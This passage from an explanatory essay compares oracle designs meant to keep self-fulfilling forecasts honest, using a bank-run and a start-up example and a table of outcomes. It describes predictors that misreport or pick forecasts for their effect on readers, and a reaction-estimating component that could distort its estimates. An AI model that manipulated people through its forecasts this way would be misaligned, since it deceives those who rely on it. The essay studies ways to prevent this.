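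The reader loses precision, sometimes a lot. If a bank run has a 59% chance without a forecast, the interval runs from 10% to 59%, but if the chance is 61%, it runs from 61% to 90%. A tiny difference in the starting chance therefore gives a completely different interval, and either one may be too wide to act on. Heitzig also describes an even-handed version that includes every self-fulfilling number, but for the start-up it gives 10% to 90%.

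A rule that leaves the oracle no choice can still hurt the people who rely on it. Under Heitzig's assumptions about readers, announcing the least fixed point gives the start-up about a 22% chance of success, compared with 40% if the oracle declines to answer and 90% if it announces 90%. Heitzig would reply that informing people unavoidably influences them, and that an oracle shouldn't be free to choose the 90% forecast for its effect. That is a good reason to take the choice away from the oracle, but not a good reason to stop the founder and her investors from making it.

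### Misreporting, choice and motive

These designs can behave differently in the bank-run example. The table assumes that the chance of a run is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast and that depositors' reactions to a range meet Heitzig's conditions. It leaves out joint scoring because that design needs a single decision-maker.

| Design | Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
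| Squared error alone | 100% | 94.6% |
| Exponential score | 91% | 91% |
| Mirror-image exponential score | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 20% | 16% |
| Consequence-invariant training with a least-harm rule | 10% | 10% |
| Set-valued oracle | 10% to 20% | between 10% and 20% |

Exponential scores remove most of the misreporting, but the oracle can still choose among fixed points and still has an incentive to favor one of them. Set-valued answers and audited publication rules remove the choice. Counterfactual scoring, zero-sum scoring and consequence-invariant training aim to remove the incentive.

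A predictor with no incentive to influence people can still make inaccurate forecasts. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing depositors, but its forecast is four points too high once they have read it. Using a fixed rule to select the forecast doesn't guarantee honesty either, because the rule will produce a distorted answer if the system that estimates people's reactions has an incentive to distort its estimates.

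Heitzig therefore suggests combining set-valued answers with the design of Bengio and colleagues. A predictor with no stake in the outcome would estimate how people would react to each possible announcement, and separate code would calculate the least fixed point from these estimates. The predictor would still have to estimate reactions to many announcements that are never made, and only its estimate for the published one could be checked against real outcomes.
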